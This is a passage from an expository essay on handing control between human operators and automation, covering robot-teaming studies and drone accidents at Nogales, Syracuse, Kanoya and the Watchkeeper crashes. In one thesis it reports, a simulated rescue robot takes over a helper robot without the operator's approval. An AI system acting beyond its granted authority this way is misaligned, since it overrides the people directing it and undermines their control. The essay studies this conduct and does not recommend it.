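Chiou and colleagues proposed two kinds of information that could reduce the conflict. If the software could predict where the operator was heading, it would not treat a detour as a failure. Detecting whether the operator was tired or busy would also help it select who should drive.

*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes a switcher that uses information on both the operator's state and intent. It has seven rules and gives priority to those for more critical situations, so slow progress alone no longer determines who drives.

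Thirteen people tested it against the earlier switcher in simulation. The ranking worked as its designers intended, reducing conflicts for control, mode changes and collisions, while completion time and workload did not differ significantly. (The paper prints the p-value for collisions as 0.23, which would not be significant, but the test statistic beside it, Z = −2.266, corresponds to 0.023.) Both systems could take control from the operator, so the experiment leaves open whether the new one is better than a button that only the operator can press, the comparison in which shared switching had fallen short in the offices.

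### A vehicle that asks the operator to decide

A machine can also stop and offer control instead of taking it. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, compared a ground vehicle that does this with one that does not. Thirty-three people watched simulated video from the vehicle, along with pictures from a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it.

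Each participant completed two missions of about ten minutes. In both, the vehicle repeatedly stopped in front of possible obstacles, such as a truck or a pile of logs. In the assisted mission, it then asked the participant to take over or let it continue. In the autonomous mission, it waited a few seconds and drove on, and the participant could not intervene.

The requests for help made participants feel more responsible for the outcome (3.85 against 2.94 on a seven-point scale) without adding to their reported mental workload (6.27 against 6.46 out of 20). Participants also rated the system as less reliable when it asked for help (4.66 against 5.15 out of 7). This may be because they saw the vehicle get through safely in the other mission, while each clip in the assisted mission ended as soon as they had decided.

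Andersson and Othman recommend the assisted arrangement. Their finding about responsibility supports this, but their finding about workload is weak because nobody had to drive. Participants who chose to take over just moved on to the next clip. For the same reason, the thesis cannot show which arrangement would complete more missions. The comparison also changed two things at once, because the operator could not stop the vehicle that made no requests. People might have felt just as responsible with no requests and a working stop button, and Andersson and Othman do recommend an emergency stop.

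Asking a person to decide is of limited use if that person is working from out-of-date information. In the clips analysed, the road was always clear by the time the vehicle arrived. When the drone's earlier picture also showed a clear road, participants took over 7.6% of the time. When it showed an obstacle, they took over 31.8% of the time, although the vehicle's own camera showed that they could go ahead. Several participants were unsure how old the drone's picture was.

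### A robot that stopped asking

*Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, looked at what happens after a robot exceeds its authority. Thirty people each led a simulated search and rescue team with two robots. HelperBot followed instructions, while RescueBot explored by itself but had to ask the participant before using HelperBot. About four minutes in, RescueBot ordered HelperBot without asking to help it clear an obstacle or carry a victim, and the participant could not prevent it.

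Here the two sides were competing for the use of HelperBot rather than for control of steering. One participant complained of losing it just when they needed it. Another had no objection and believed that the robots had acted entirely on their decisions.

RescueBot then promised all participants that it would do better. For half of them, it also began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and a new button let these participants forbid it to call on HelperBot. Nine of the 15 people in this group used the button. The group's average trust score kept falling, from 63.8 before the incident to 61.7 just after it and 55.1 at the end. In the group that received only the promise, the score fell from 66.3 to 60.2 and then 58.8. The difference between the groups was not significant. Kroon suggests that the button may have kept reminding people of what RescueBot had done.

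RescueBot acted without approval with every participant, so the study has no comparison group to show how much this reduced trust. The simulation also became much slower as it went on, which participants complained about and which may have lowered their trust too. Kroon didn't test whether acting without approval helped the rescue, though it might have, since RescueBot was doing something useful at the time. The study gives some reason to doubt that returning authority afterwards will restore trust, but it can't show whether the robot should have waited for permission.

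### When a machine should take control

The evidence is strongest for letting a trained operator switch modes at will with a button. This arrangement outperformed manual driving in the maze and again in the offices, where the task was different and the robot was real.

The most convincing case for letting the robot switch control modes as well is when the operator has stopped steering. If the robot is standing still while its operator sorts cards, the software can start driving without interrupting anything. The maze results are consistent with this, though learning may explain much of the gain. Chiou and colleagues also see the software as a backup for an operator who is incapacitated or has lost contact with the robot. That may be the best reason to have the software, but they did not test this use.

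Slow progress is a poor reason to take control from someone who is actively steering. The software needs some evidence of what that person is trying to do, and it should also account for the drawbacks of switching. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes rules for transferring control that weigh the quality of the decision against delay and the effort of coordination. The first Birmingham switcher had no such rules while it was running, so it gave interrupting a half-finished manoeuvre no more weight than starting an idle robot.

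Chiou and colleagues suggest letting the operator and the software negotiate over control. An operator could refuse to give up control mid-manoeuvre, and the software could insist if the situation were critical. Their tests had few critical situations. The simulated robot's top speed was 0.4 metres per second, well below walking pace, and collisions averaged less than one per run in both tests of shared switching. The software also reacted to lost progress, not to an approaching wall. The tests therefore give little guidance on whether a machine should take control from an active operator to prevent a crash.

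## The Predator B crash at Nogales in 2006: a handover that shut off the engine

Control of an unmanned vehicle can also pass between two workstations while the same person keeps flying it. In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a pilot in Arizona unintentionally shut off the engine of a Predator B, the large drone the US Air Force calls the MQ-9 Reaper, during such a handover. The aircraft glided for about 17 minutes and hit a hillside northwest of Nogales, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was injured.

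U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned the aircraft and used it to watch the Mexican border. The manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot and the maintenance staff. This was the first unmanned aircraft crash that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency for transport accidents, had investigated, according to *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007).

### One lever with two functions

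The ground control station held two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the second. Either console could do either job, so the second served as a backup. Each had a "condition lever" whose function, according to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), depended on which job the console was doing.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
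|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve, so the engine can run | Opens the camera's iris wider |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, which stops the engine | Locks the iris where it is |
| Aft | Feathers the propeller (turns its blades edge-on to the wind) | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle.

The first console had already failed to make contact with the aircraft before takeoff that evening. On advice from the manufacturer's support staff, a technician swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles. Both then worked, and the aircraft took off almost two hours late.

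The accident pilot took over at 3 a.m., the start of a two-hour shift. Soon afterwards a screen on the first console went blank, then came back with frozen data. Crews called this a lockup, and a log in the station listed 16 since the previous December. The pilot decided to switch to the second console.

The checklist for switching consoles had five steps. The pilot was to turn on the stability system, set the ignition to "hot", and then match three controls to their positions on the other console, beginning with the condition lever. A pilot was also supposed to be in each seat, ready to switch back. The pilot told investigators that he had checked the stability system and the ignition. However, he had not used the checklist, and had not matched the levers because he was in a "hurry". The Border Patrol agent had left the station, and the technician should have acted as co-pilot and helped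 with the checklist but did not.

Control passed to the second console at 03:32:57. Its condition lever was still in the middle, so the fuel valve closed.

### A failure that looked like another frozen screen

The pilot soon noticed that the aircraft was losing height, but he did not know why. A pilot's head-up display normally includes engine data, which turn red when something is wrong. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, reports that the second console was not showing these graphics because camera operators had no use for them.

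An engine-out warning appeared on a lower screen four seconds after the switch, but the screen also showed a lot of other information, including several highlighted warnings in no order of priority. An alarm sounded too, but the station used the same tone for every fault. The technician heard it and thought that the aircraft had lost its satellite connection. He may have been right, since an aircraft without engine power runs on its battery and shuts down some equipment, including the satellite system, to save electricity. But this did not lead him to the engine failure.

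The camera picture disappeared 14 seconds after the engine warning. By then the pilot was probably looking at a blank head-up display, with no easy way to tell whether the aircraft was responding to him. According to the technician, the pilot said the second console had locked up as well, but the recorded data later showed that it had not. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly worked out what was wrong.

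His experience made that harder, because he had 519 hours on the smaller Predator A, which has no condition lever to match during a switch, and only 27 on the Predator B. A second lockup would also have seemed plausible to anyone who had worked with these consoles for long.

### Why the lost-link procedure could not save it

If both consoles really had frozen, it made sense to cut the radio link. The aircraft would then start its lost-link procedure, which the pilot understood to be a climb to 15,000 feet followed by a programmed route, while the crew tried to regain control from a nearby mobile ground station that had been running throughout the flight. The pilot said he decided to cut the link. The technician said he told the pilot they needed to cut it, and that he threw the circuit breaker himself.

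The procedure depended on a working engine. Radar and telemetry indicate that the aircraft began to follow its programmed route but kept sinking. The main radio link needed a clear line of sight, so once the aircraft had dropped too low, neither ground station could reach it.

The aircraft also could not restart its own engine. Its automatic restart worked only with the condition lever in the running range, and the software could not move the fuel valve. Cutting the link therefore gave the software control of the route, but neither the crew nor the software could then turn the fuel back on. The automatic ignition also needed the satellite system, which the aircraft had shut off to save its battery. Carrigan, Long and colleagues, in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, call this a single-point failure that a proper reliability analysis could have anticipated.

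The programmed route also differed from what the pilot expected. The pilot who set up the mission had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, and nobody raised it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. An aircraft already above its lost-link altitude skips the initial climb. The NTSB argues that a higher setting would have kept the aircraft up and improved the chance of regaining contact. That would be true of an aircraft with power, but a higher setting seems unlikely to have helped much when the aircraft was gliding.

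The pilot had phoned his instructor, who was in a building across the ramp. The instructor arrived shortly after the technician had cut the link, looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong positions, but by then it was too late to use them.

### An unused checklist and an unchecked handover

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the pilot switched consoles without using the checklist, which shut the fuel valve, and that no flight instructor was in the control station. CBP had approved this pilot only on condition that an instructor was present. The contributing factors were "repeated and unresolved console lockups", the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures, and CBP's inadequate surveillance of its drone programme.

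Good evidence supports this reading. The pilot had not completed five of his training events, two of them on handover procedures. His records showed no specific training in switching between consoles. The instructor's quick diagnosis also suggests that his presence would have made a difference. According to Werfelman, NTSB chairman Mark Rosenker said that "the pilot is still the pilot", whether at a remote console or on a flight deck.

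Carrigan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put more weight on the design. They describe the accident as mode confusion, in which someone overlooks the state of a system and is then surprised by its behavior. In their view, the console should have given a warning and refused the transfer if the levers did not match. They think more training would not be enough, because people make mistakes even when they know the procedure.

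The switch at Nogales transferred control of the engine to the second console, with its levers in whatever positions they had been left. A lever left in position is in effect a continuing command, so when the handover took place, a camera setting became a command to stop the engine. This was not a conflict over authority, since the pilot wanted the engine to run and the software was not programmed with a competing goal. The only protection against the error was a checklist, which pilots would need mostly when a console had just failed and they were under pressure.

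The same thing had happened in July 2004 to an Altair, a very similar General Atomics aircraft that the US Coast Guard was operating. Its engine shut down after the crew switched positions, but they managed to restart it. The mistake was therefore not unique to one poorly trained pilot, and the manufacturer had almost two years' warning.

Carrigan and colleagues criticise the NTSB for concentrating on operators' errors. The criticism is fair for the statement of probable cause, but less fair for the recommendations. In its letter, the NTSB says that giving one lever two functions can cause "an unsafe condition", and its first recommendation is to change the equipment. Either a completed checklist or a lockout would have kept the engine running that night, but a lockout would also work when a pilot in a hurry skips the checklist.

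A check that the two consoles' levers match would need some care to build, because pilots switch consoles when the first one has failed, and a frozen console may not be able to report its lever positions. Designers could instead compare the second console's lever positions with the last commands the aircraft received.

### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB issued 22 recommendations, 17 to CBP and five to the Federal Aviation Administration. General Atomics or CBP had already proposed a lockout for mismatched levers, but the NTSB could not judge it in 2007 because neither had released the design details investigators asked for.

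Concannon and Worrells, in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System*, report that General Atomics later changed both software and hardware to eliminate accidental shutdowns, but they do not describe the changes. In 2012 they also surveyed pilots and sensor operators, two-thirds of them from CBP, about whether various measures were in place. The table gives the answers relevant to control.

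| Measure that the NTSB had recommended | Crew members who agreed it was in place, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| Prevention of accidental engine shutdowns | 34 |
| Adequate visual warnings of critical faults | 28 |
| Adequate audible warnings of critical faults | 24 |
| Engine restart without a link to the ground station | 32 |
| Adequate steps to find and correct the causes of lockups | 28 |
| A backup pilot readily available | 26 |

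These numbers are encouraging, but they come from crews' opinions rather than tests of the equipment. Concannon also worked for General Atomics. The same crew members were much less happy with the station as a whole: 22 of the 39 disagreed that its layout reflected modern human factors engineering, the study of how to fit equipment to the people who use it.

Consoles continued to freeze elsewhere after the Nogales crash. In 2016, a U.S. Air Force crew was flying an MQ-1B, an armed version of the Predator A, when their console locked up and they lost the datalink at the same moment. They switched consoles, but the aircraft crashed. A particular sequence of selections on the head-up display could trigger the lockup.

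### The wrong lever at Syracuse

In June 2020, an Air Force MQ-9 crashed at Syracuse, New York, after its pilot reached for the flap lever during takeoff and pulled the condition lever by mistake. The Air Force's accident board attributed this partly to fixation on the head-up display and the takeoff profile, which is similar to the attentional tunnelling that the Toulouse researchers studied. According to *USAF MQ-9A Reaper Lever Confusion*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, the board also criticised the console because the two levers were close together and the same colour, with no markings or safety guard.

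At Nogales the pilot never touched the condition lever, but its function changed when he switched consoles. A lockout on mismatched levers would have prevented that accident. It would not have helped at Syracuse, where there was no handover and the lever's function stayed the same, but the pilot's hand went to the wrong place. A guard over the lever would probably have helped there, though not at Nogales.

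In both accidents, a single lever could stop the engine of a flying aircraft without any further check. The NTSB's first recommendation, to make sure that accidental shutdowns did not occur, was broad enough to cover both, but the NTSB had addressed it to CBP, not to the Air Force. An obvious remedy would be to require confirmation before the fuel valve closes in flight, although a crew with an engine fire would not want a long delay.

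### Other handovers to the wrong setting

Several later Air Force accidents repeated part of the Nogales pattern. The U.S. Air Force found that before a December 2012 crash in Nevada, a crew converting a console from the MQ-1 to the MQ-9 had set up its throttle incorrectly. With the throttle anywhere short of fully forward, the engine could produce reverse thrust. The pilot did not recognise this and let the aircraft slow until it stalled. In November 2015, a second ground station took over an MQ-9 that had a generator fault, but the station's crew had not calibrated their equipment for that aircraft. The MQ-9 also went into reverse thrust and stalled, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

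The closest parallel, at Kanoya Air Base in Japan in August 2023, involved a handover from software to a pilot. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, an MQ-9A touched down normally under manual control, and the pilot pulled the throttle back to idle. Three seconds after touchdown, the aircraft lost its command link. Its software applied full power and the aircraft took off again, as designed.

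The link came back six seconds after the aircraft left the ground. Control returned automatically to the pilot, whose throttle was still at idle, so engine power dropped to idle. The aircraft stalled four seconds later. When the pilot pushed the throttle forward, he also raised the nose too steeply, which made the stall worse. The aircraft hit the runway and was a total loss, costing $21.5 million.

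The crew had 15 seconds between losing the link and regaining it. Standard practice was to move the throttle to full power, as the software had done, or to switch off the ground data terminal so that the link could not return. Switching off the terminal had made recovery impossible at Nogales, but at Kanoya it would have let the software continue a climb that was going well. The right action depended on what the aircraft was doing, which both crews had misunderstood or overlooked.

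The U.S. Air Force board named two causes: the loss of the link and the crew's failure to carry out and verify the go-around procedure. It explained how the throttle automatically returned to idle but did not list this as a cause. Inexperience is a weaker explanation at Kanoya than at Nogales, because the Kanoya pilot had more than 1,500 flight hours on the MQ-9A and was qualified as an instructor. The crew also knew about the link problems, which they had encountered daily during the deployment.

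These accidents strengthen the case for checking control positions at a handover, because crews with very different levels of experience made the same mistake. They do not show how often it happens, since accident reports leave out the presumably many times that crews switched consoles or regained lost links without harm.

### Newer consoles alongside the old arrangement

General Atomics has since developed new ground stations. ASDNews' *New Block 50 Ground Control Station Flies MQ-9 Reaper* (2019) reports that a redesigned cockpit was first used to fly an MQ-9 in January 2019 and lets one person operate the aircraft from a single seat. General Atomics Aeronautical Systems' web page *Ground Control Stations (GCS)* lists another new design, for the later MQ-9B, alongside the older Block 30 station.

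The two-console arrangement remained in service, however. In December 2024, a crew in Missouri lost engine power on an MQ-9A over the Mediterranean and tried switching workstations in case the pilot's console was at fault. Task & Purpose's *Details in an Air Force crash report open window on drone flights* (2025) explains that both workstations could still fly the aircraft. The switch did not help because the propeller had come uncoupled from the engine, and investigators did not fault the crew. It is unclear whether the Air Force's existing consoles now block a transfer when the lever positions do not match, or whether a guard has been added to their condition levers since Syracuse.

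## Two Watchkeeper crashes after crews overrode the landing protections

Watchkeeper, a British Army drone, lands itself. On 16 October 2014 and again on 2 November 2015, a Watchkeeper's software registered a touchdown while the aircraft was still in the air. The software then moved the tail to push the nose down, as it would on a runway, and the aircraft crashed. Both crews had selected an override that stopped the aircraft from abandoning the landing.

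### A crew that cannot move the controls

Watchkeeper is a surveillance aircraft with a wingspan of about 11 metres and a maximum weight of 500 kilograms. Thales UK is the main contractor, and Elbit Systems supplied the aircraft. The pilot sits in a control station the size of a shipping container, beside a payload operator who runs the camera and radar.

Nobody in the station can move a control surface directly. A computer on the ground checks each flight command against the terrain, the permitted airspace and the gliding distance to an emergency landing site. The onboard computer then checks the command again and, if it is valid, moves the ailerons, flaps and tail. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the official investigation of the 2015 crash, describes the crew's control of these surfaces as "indirect". In Mercier and colleagues' terms, the onboard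 computer has a control guarantee over the surfaces and the crew has no access to them. Unlike the MQ-9 pilot at Kanoya, a Watchkeeper pilot cannot land by hand.

The crew has more say over whether a landing goes ahead. The software can abort a landing, and the crew can too by pressing a dedicated key. An override removes some or all of the software's ability to abort but doesn't affect the crew's.

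### The automatic landing

The aircraft follows the same sequence each time:

1. At the *connect point*, the last waypoint before the runway, it lowers its flaps, slows from about 65 to 55 knots and switches on two laser altimeters, which measure height by bouncing light off the ground. It then climbs or descends to join a three-degree path to the runway.
2. At the *final approach point*, at least 1,200 metres from touchdown, it begins to give priority to holding that path. If it strays too far to the side or too far above or below, it aborts.
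3. At the *underrun point*, between 500 and 2,000 metres out, it uses the laser altimeters to correct any error in its GPS height.
4. Seven metres (23 feet) above the runway, it halves its angle of descent and lines up its nose with the runway.
5. At one metre, the software starts looking for signs of a touchdown.
6. Once the software has registered a touchdown and ruled out a bounce, it moves the tail to press the nose wheel onto the runway for steering, and idles the engine. The aircraft has no wheel brakes, so a cable across the runway stops it.

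If the landing is aborted before the last stage, the aircraft climbs away to a go-around point and the crew's screen shows the reason. The crew can then try again, with or without selecting an override.

The inquiry lists 20 conditions that make the aircraft abort by itself. Twelve have their own override. The table gives some examples.

| Reason for the abort | Specific override |
|---|---|
| Too far above or below the approach path | "Ground Proximity" |
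| Too close to the ground before the underrun point | "Altitude Deviation" |
| Too far to one side | "Lateral Deviation" |
| No communication with the ground station | "No Comm" |
| Laser altimeters disagree, or one has failed | "Altitude Difference" |
| Airspeed out of limits | None |
| Aircraft bounces too hard | None |
| Touchdown sequence not completed in time | None |

The labels in the first two rows are swapped, a known fault that crews worked around. When cloud below the aircraft was likely to set off a false ground-proximity warning, the instruction on their reference cards was to select "Altitude Deviation", which turned off the correct protection despite its label. The inquiry did not count the swap among the causes of the crash. It would be more dangerous in an emergency that the cards did not cover, because a crew relying on the labels would disable the wrong protection.

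*Master override* turns off all 20 automatic aborts at once. After the crew selects it, the aircraft will try to land unless they press the abort key.

### Three approaches in fog

The aircraft lost in 2015, WK006, took off from Boscombe Down in Wiltshire just after 11 a.m. on a training flight. The pilot and payload operator had finished their Watchkeeper course almost three weeks earlier. Their captain, an instructor with 92 hours of live flying on the type, sat behind them. Visibility on the ground was 150 metres, and the captain saw the fog as a good chance to show the others what the radar could do. The early forecasts were for the weather to improve by the afternoon, but it did not.

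When the crew brought WK006 back to land, a ground radar that normally guides the aircraft down was out of order, so the aircraft had to land by GPS, which was an accepted practice. Because of the cloud, the crew selected the "Altitude Deviation" override, as their cards advised.

The aircraft was about 110 metres up at the connect point, but fog just beneath it reflected the laser beams, so both altimeters read less than a metre.

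| | First approach | Second approach | Third approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter readings at the connect point (metres) | 0.53 and 0.85 | 0.25 and 0.78 | 0.34 and 0.94 |
| False touchdown registered | No | Yes | Yes |
| Master override | Off | Off | On |
| Outcome | Automatic abort | Automatic abort | Crash |

On each approach, the low readings made the software start checking for touchdown more than 100 metres too early. It then allows the aircraft 2.8 seconds to touch down and start rolling freely. WK006 was still flying when the time ran out, so the software aborted the first two landings and displayed "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT".

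After the first abort, the crew sent the land command again, hoping the aircraft would resume its approach. Instead, it turned towards the start of the whole landing route, and they pressed the abort key six seconds later. After this second abort, they discussed the problem with the authorising officer, a civilian contractor with 435 hours on Watchkeeper who had approved the flight. At 15:45 they selected master override.

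WK006 passed the connect point for the third time at 15:49:46. Within four seconds, at a true height of 325 feet, its software had registered a touchdown, then a bounce, then a final landing. The 2.8-second limit expired as before, but this time the aircraft did not abort. It flew steadily down the approach path for almost another minute. At 23 feet it began to level off, and the software immediately pushed the nose down, the next step for an aircraft on the ground. WK006 hit the ground less than two seconds later at an angle of 35 degrees, just over 100 metres short of its touchdown point. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was beyond economical repair.

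### How the software inferred a touchdown

Watchkeeper has no switch on its main wheels to detect the ground. A prototype had the same kind of switch as the Hermes 450, Watchkeeper's forerunner. But some of the Hermes switches had failed, and the Army wanted an aircraft that could use rough strips, where a switch was more likely to be damaged. Thales therefore chose to infer touchdown from the aircraft's motion.

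When an aircraft lands, its main wheels hit the runway first, which gives it an upward jolt, and then its nose drops. The software combines the two signs. It registers a touchdown when

*d* − *q* > 7

for a tenth of a second. Here *q* is the pitch rate in degrees per second, which is negative when the nose is dropping. The term *d* is a measure, in metres per second squared, of how far the aircraft's acceleration departs from that of steady flight. It is positive for a jolt like that of a landing and negative when the aircraft is briefly "light", as a car is going over a hump. The two terms have different units, so the 7 is simply a threshold that the designers set.

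A landing makes *d* positive and *q* negative, and both raise the total. But a fast enough drop of the nose can also meet the test, without any jolt. WK006 was above the approach path when it reached the connect point, so it pitched down at up to 12 degrees per second to join the path. At that rate, −*q* adds 12 to the total, and the test is met as long as *d* is above −5. The aircraft was light at that moment, which lowered *d*, but not enough to fail the test.

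An aircraft in flight could also easily satisfy the check for a bounce. The software registered a bounce because the aircraft was light, and registered the end of the bounce when *d* rose to about 1, or a tenth of normal gravity. It checks for only one bounce, so from then on it treated WK006 as being on the ground.

The motion test was supposed to run only in the last metre of descent, where a sudden drop of the nose would probably mean a landing. That safeguard depended entirely on the laser altimeters. Their manufacturer, Noptel, states an effective range of 1 to 50 metres, but the connect point was at about 110 metres. A correct reading there was unlikely, so almost any reading that the software accepted would be false. The Defence Safety Authority considered it reasonable to switch the altimeters on at that point to test them, but not to act on their readings. The GPS and barometric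 instruments also measured the aircraft's height, but the software did not compare the laser readings with either of them until the underrun point.

The aircraft had one mechanical switch, on its nose gear, which keeps the laser and radar from operating on the ground. The landing software did not use it. The switch would have been an imperfect check on its own, because the nose wheel touches down last and the tail moves to press it down, but it could have shown that the aircraft was still in the air when the software registered a landing at 325 feet.

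### The 20-metre window and the loss of WK031

The earlier aircraft, WK031, crashed while landing at West Wales Airport, where Thales was running test flights. The same software fault caused the crash, but through a different sequence of events.

As well as cancelling aborts, master override makes the software start checking for a touchdown at a height of 20 metres. This is because the software stops using the laser altimeters if it detects a fault in them, or a disagreement between them, after the underrun point. It then has only GPS height, which may be some metres out. With a one-metre window, an aircraft whose GPS height read too high could be on the runway before the software started checking.

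This solution creates another problem, because an aircraft at 20 metres has several seconds left to fly, and any sharp movement in that time may look like a landing. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) explains that reflections from a wet runway gave WK031 false altimeter readings and that a gust of wind then caused a sharp movement.

The 20-metre rule played no part in the loss of WK006. The software stopped using the aircraft's altimeters when they disagreed at the underrun point, but it had already registered the aircraft as on the ground 36 seconds earlier. At the connect point, the two readings had been close enough to count as valid, so the software applied the ordinary one-metre rule to false heights. Fixing only the 20-metre window would not have protected WK006.

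### A warning between the crashes

On 10 February 2015, before the full report on the WK031 crash was ready, the Military Aviation Authority issued the investigators' safety advice about the landing software. WK006 crashed almost nine months later.

The advice went to the defence ministry's Unmanned Air Systems Team, which managed the aircraft. The team treated the advice as a matter of capability rather than safety. It reasoned that an aircraft with this fault would probably crash on the runway, where it was unlikely to kill anyone, and that the weather that led to the first crash was unlikely to recur. The Army resumed flying Watchkeeper in March.

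Thales suggested several changes, including modifying the altimeters, adding a physical sensor on the wheels, and removing or altering the touchdown test when master override was on. The last change would have dealt with the step that failed in both crashes, but the aircraft would then have needed another way to establish that it had landed. None of these changes was simple, and the work stalled. The team was waiting for the full WK031 report, while Thales was waiting for instructions from the team. No rule required anyone to respond formally to safety advice, and the team had no active independent safety adviser from the end of January until May.

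The team correctly predicted where the next aircraft would crash and that nobody would be hurt, but it was wrong to focus on whether the same weather would return. Fog and a routine pitch-down had the same effect on the software as a wet runway and a gust. The team needed to know how many ordinary events could make the software falsely register a landing, and nobody had established that. The authority's director general, commenting on the WK006 report, called the team's decision "an unusual judgement". He also warned that the investigators had never understood the software well enough to say whether there were other ways to trigger the fault. They could read Elbit's specification only under the supervision of Thales and its joint venture with Elbit.

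### What the inquiry blamed

*Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK006) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (December 2016) identified three causal factors, which led directly to the crash: the use of laser height at the connect point, the cloud there, and the flawed software logic. It also listed 11 contributory factors, which made the crash more likely. These included the selection of master override and the decision-making that led the crew to select it too early.

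That ranking seems reasonable because the crew had no good way of knowing what master override would do, even though WK006 would almost certainly have aborted a third time without it. The technical manual described the aircraft as able to fly in all weathers. Its official clearance for service set no limits on cloud or visibility for landing, and the reference cards included a procedure for landing in low cloud, which crews had come to regard as normal. Thales had restricted its own landings with cloud at the connect point since 2013, but had not told the Army or the ministry's airworthiness authority. The Defence Safety Authority lists this among the contributory factors, and it seems the easiest of them to have put right.

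The screen did not help much either. "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT" correctly indicated that the aircraft had not completed its landing in the time allowed, but not why the software expected a landing at 360 feet. On the second and third approaches the screen also briefly showed "Air Jump", the software's term for a bounce. The investigators, who had studied the specification, concluded that this meant the software had registered a touchdown, but to the crew it was probably just an odd message. The Toulouse operators who saw their robot's mode change had a similar problem, since their display showed the change but not the reason.

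Those messages mattered because the crew could still have fixed the problem. Any abort, including a manual one, resets the software's record to "in the air". After WK006 registered its landing, the crew had nearly a minute in which pressing the abort key would have saved the aircraft, but only about a second and a half once the nose went down.

The crew also had weak support. The authorising officer had no specific training for the role and did not put on a headset, so could not fully discuss the problem with them. The flying supervisor was not qualified on Watchkeeper and learned of the difficulty only when the aircraft crashed. The director general complained of a lack of "aviation mindedness" throughout the programme. Better supervision could have slowed the decision but might not have changed it, since a supervisor would have been reading the same manuals.

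### When an override is justified

There are good reasons to have a master override. Thales recommended it for when going around again could put lives at greater risk. The director general accepted it as a last resort, for example when the aircraft is low on fuel. RQ-4D pilots inhibit their aircraft's automatic go-around for a similar reason, to avoid climbing back into ice.

Watchkeeper needs an override more than a crewed aircraft does. For automatic landings in very poor visibility, EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.119 Mode selection and switching* (2022), a European certification rule, requires that the system normally need no manual selections below 500 feet, except to disconnect it or choose an automatic go-around. A pilot on board who disconnects the system can fly the aircraft by hand. If Watchkeeper's software keeps aborting the landing, the crew cannot take over by hand, and without an override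 the aircraft will stay up until its fuel runs out.

WK006 was far from that point. It had taken off with about 14 hours of fuel and had used less than five. The captain felt some pressure to land within the booked half-hour slot and before the crew's duty period ended, but no other aircraft was due and the crew had about three hours of duty left. Darkness was a better reason to hurry, because sunset was at 16:43 and neither the crew nor the ground team was used to landing at night.

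The investigators thought the crew could have held, sought advice or waited for better weather. Waiting alone might not have helped much. Conditions improved slightly an hour after the crash, but the new weather category still allowed for cloud as low as 200 feet, well below the connect point. Advice was more likely to help, because someone at Thales might have mentioned the company's restriction on cloud. The crew could also have redrawn the landing route so that the aircraft reached the connect point already on the approach path, with no need to pitch down. The investigators later suggested that this might reduce the risk of a false touchdown.

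A more basic objection to this override is that it might have failed even a crew that needed it. If WK006 had been almost out of fuel in the same fog, master override would have been the right choice, and the aircraft could still have dived into the runway, depending on how sharply it pitched down. The altimeters were just as wrong on the first approach, but the software did not register a touchdown.

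An abort made the aircraft climb away and also cleared the false landing from the software's record. The crew wanted to prevent the climb, but they did not know about the second function and would have wanted to keep it. Master override cancelled both. A safer design would let the crew rule out a go-around while the software kept checking whether the aircraft was on the ground. The inquiry similarly recommended modifying the software so that it cannot register a landing, or act on one, in the air.

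The override was also far broader than the crew's problem. The time limit had stopped them twice, and because it was one of the eight conditions without their own override, the crew could get round it only by switching off the other 19 protections as well. A specific override for the time limit would have left more of these in place, including the altimeter check at the underrun point. With master override off, the altimeters' disagreement there should have made WK006 abort at 136 feet, which would have cleared the false landing. The designers had apparently not worked out which protections depended on one another. Separate switches for every protection are not necessarily the answer, since an override for the time limit alone would have hidden the one symptom the crew could see.

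### WK042 and faulty airspeed data

Faulty data could also mislead Watchkeeper's software in other phases of flight. WK042 was lost over Cardigan Bay, off west Wales, on 3 February 2017. The Defence Safety Authority's inquiry, *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2018), concerns how the software responded to faulty airspeed data. The landing overrides only have an effect during landing, so the crew had not switched off a protection.

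In each accident, the computer controlled the aircraft using a false measurement. Watchkeeper takes its airspeed from two probes that measure air pressure, and uses it to stay within safe limits. If the measurement is wrong, the computer's corrections can be wrong too. On an aircraft with manual controls, a pilot who notices the error can ignore the reading and fly by attitude and engine power. A Watchkeeper crew can send a different command, but the same computer has to carry it out.

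Seven weeks later another Watchkeeper, WK043, was lost over the same bay, so the Defence Safety Authority (2019) held a further inquiry. According to UST Media, the Army declared Watchkeeper fully operational after a second version entered service in 2019.

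## When the link is lost: going home or carrying on

When a crew programs a lost-link procedure into an unmanned vehicle, it gives the software authority in advance. While the link works, an operator can usually take control from the software. Once the link fails, the software has sole control until the link returns. It gains no freedom of choice, though, and carries out instructions from people who could not know where the vehicle would be, which of its parts would be working or why the link had failed.

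### Four things a vehicle can do

Designers build most lost-link procedures from four actions, often in sequence. Cantwell's RQ-4D, for example, holds for three hours and then goes home.

| Action | When it makes sense | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The link will probably return soon | Enough fuel or battery to wait |
| Land, or stop on the ground | Going further would be dangerous | Clear ground below, or a safe place to stand |
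| Return home | The link may be gone for good | A correct home position, a clear route and enough power to get there |
| Continue the mission | The task needs no further decisions from the operator | A plan that still suits the situation |

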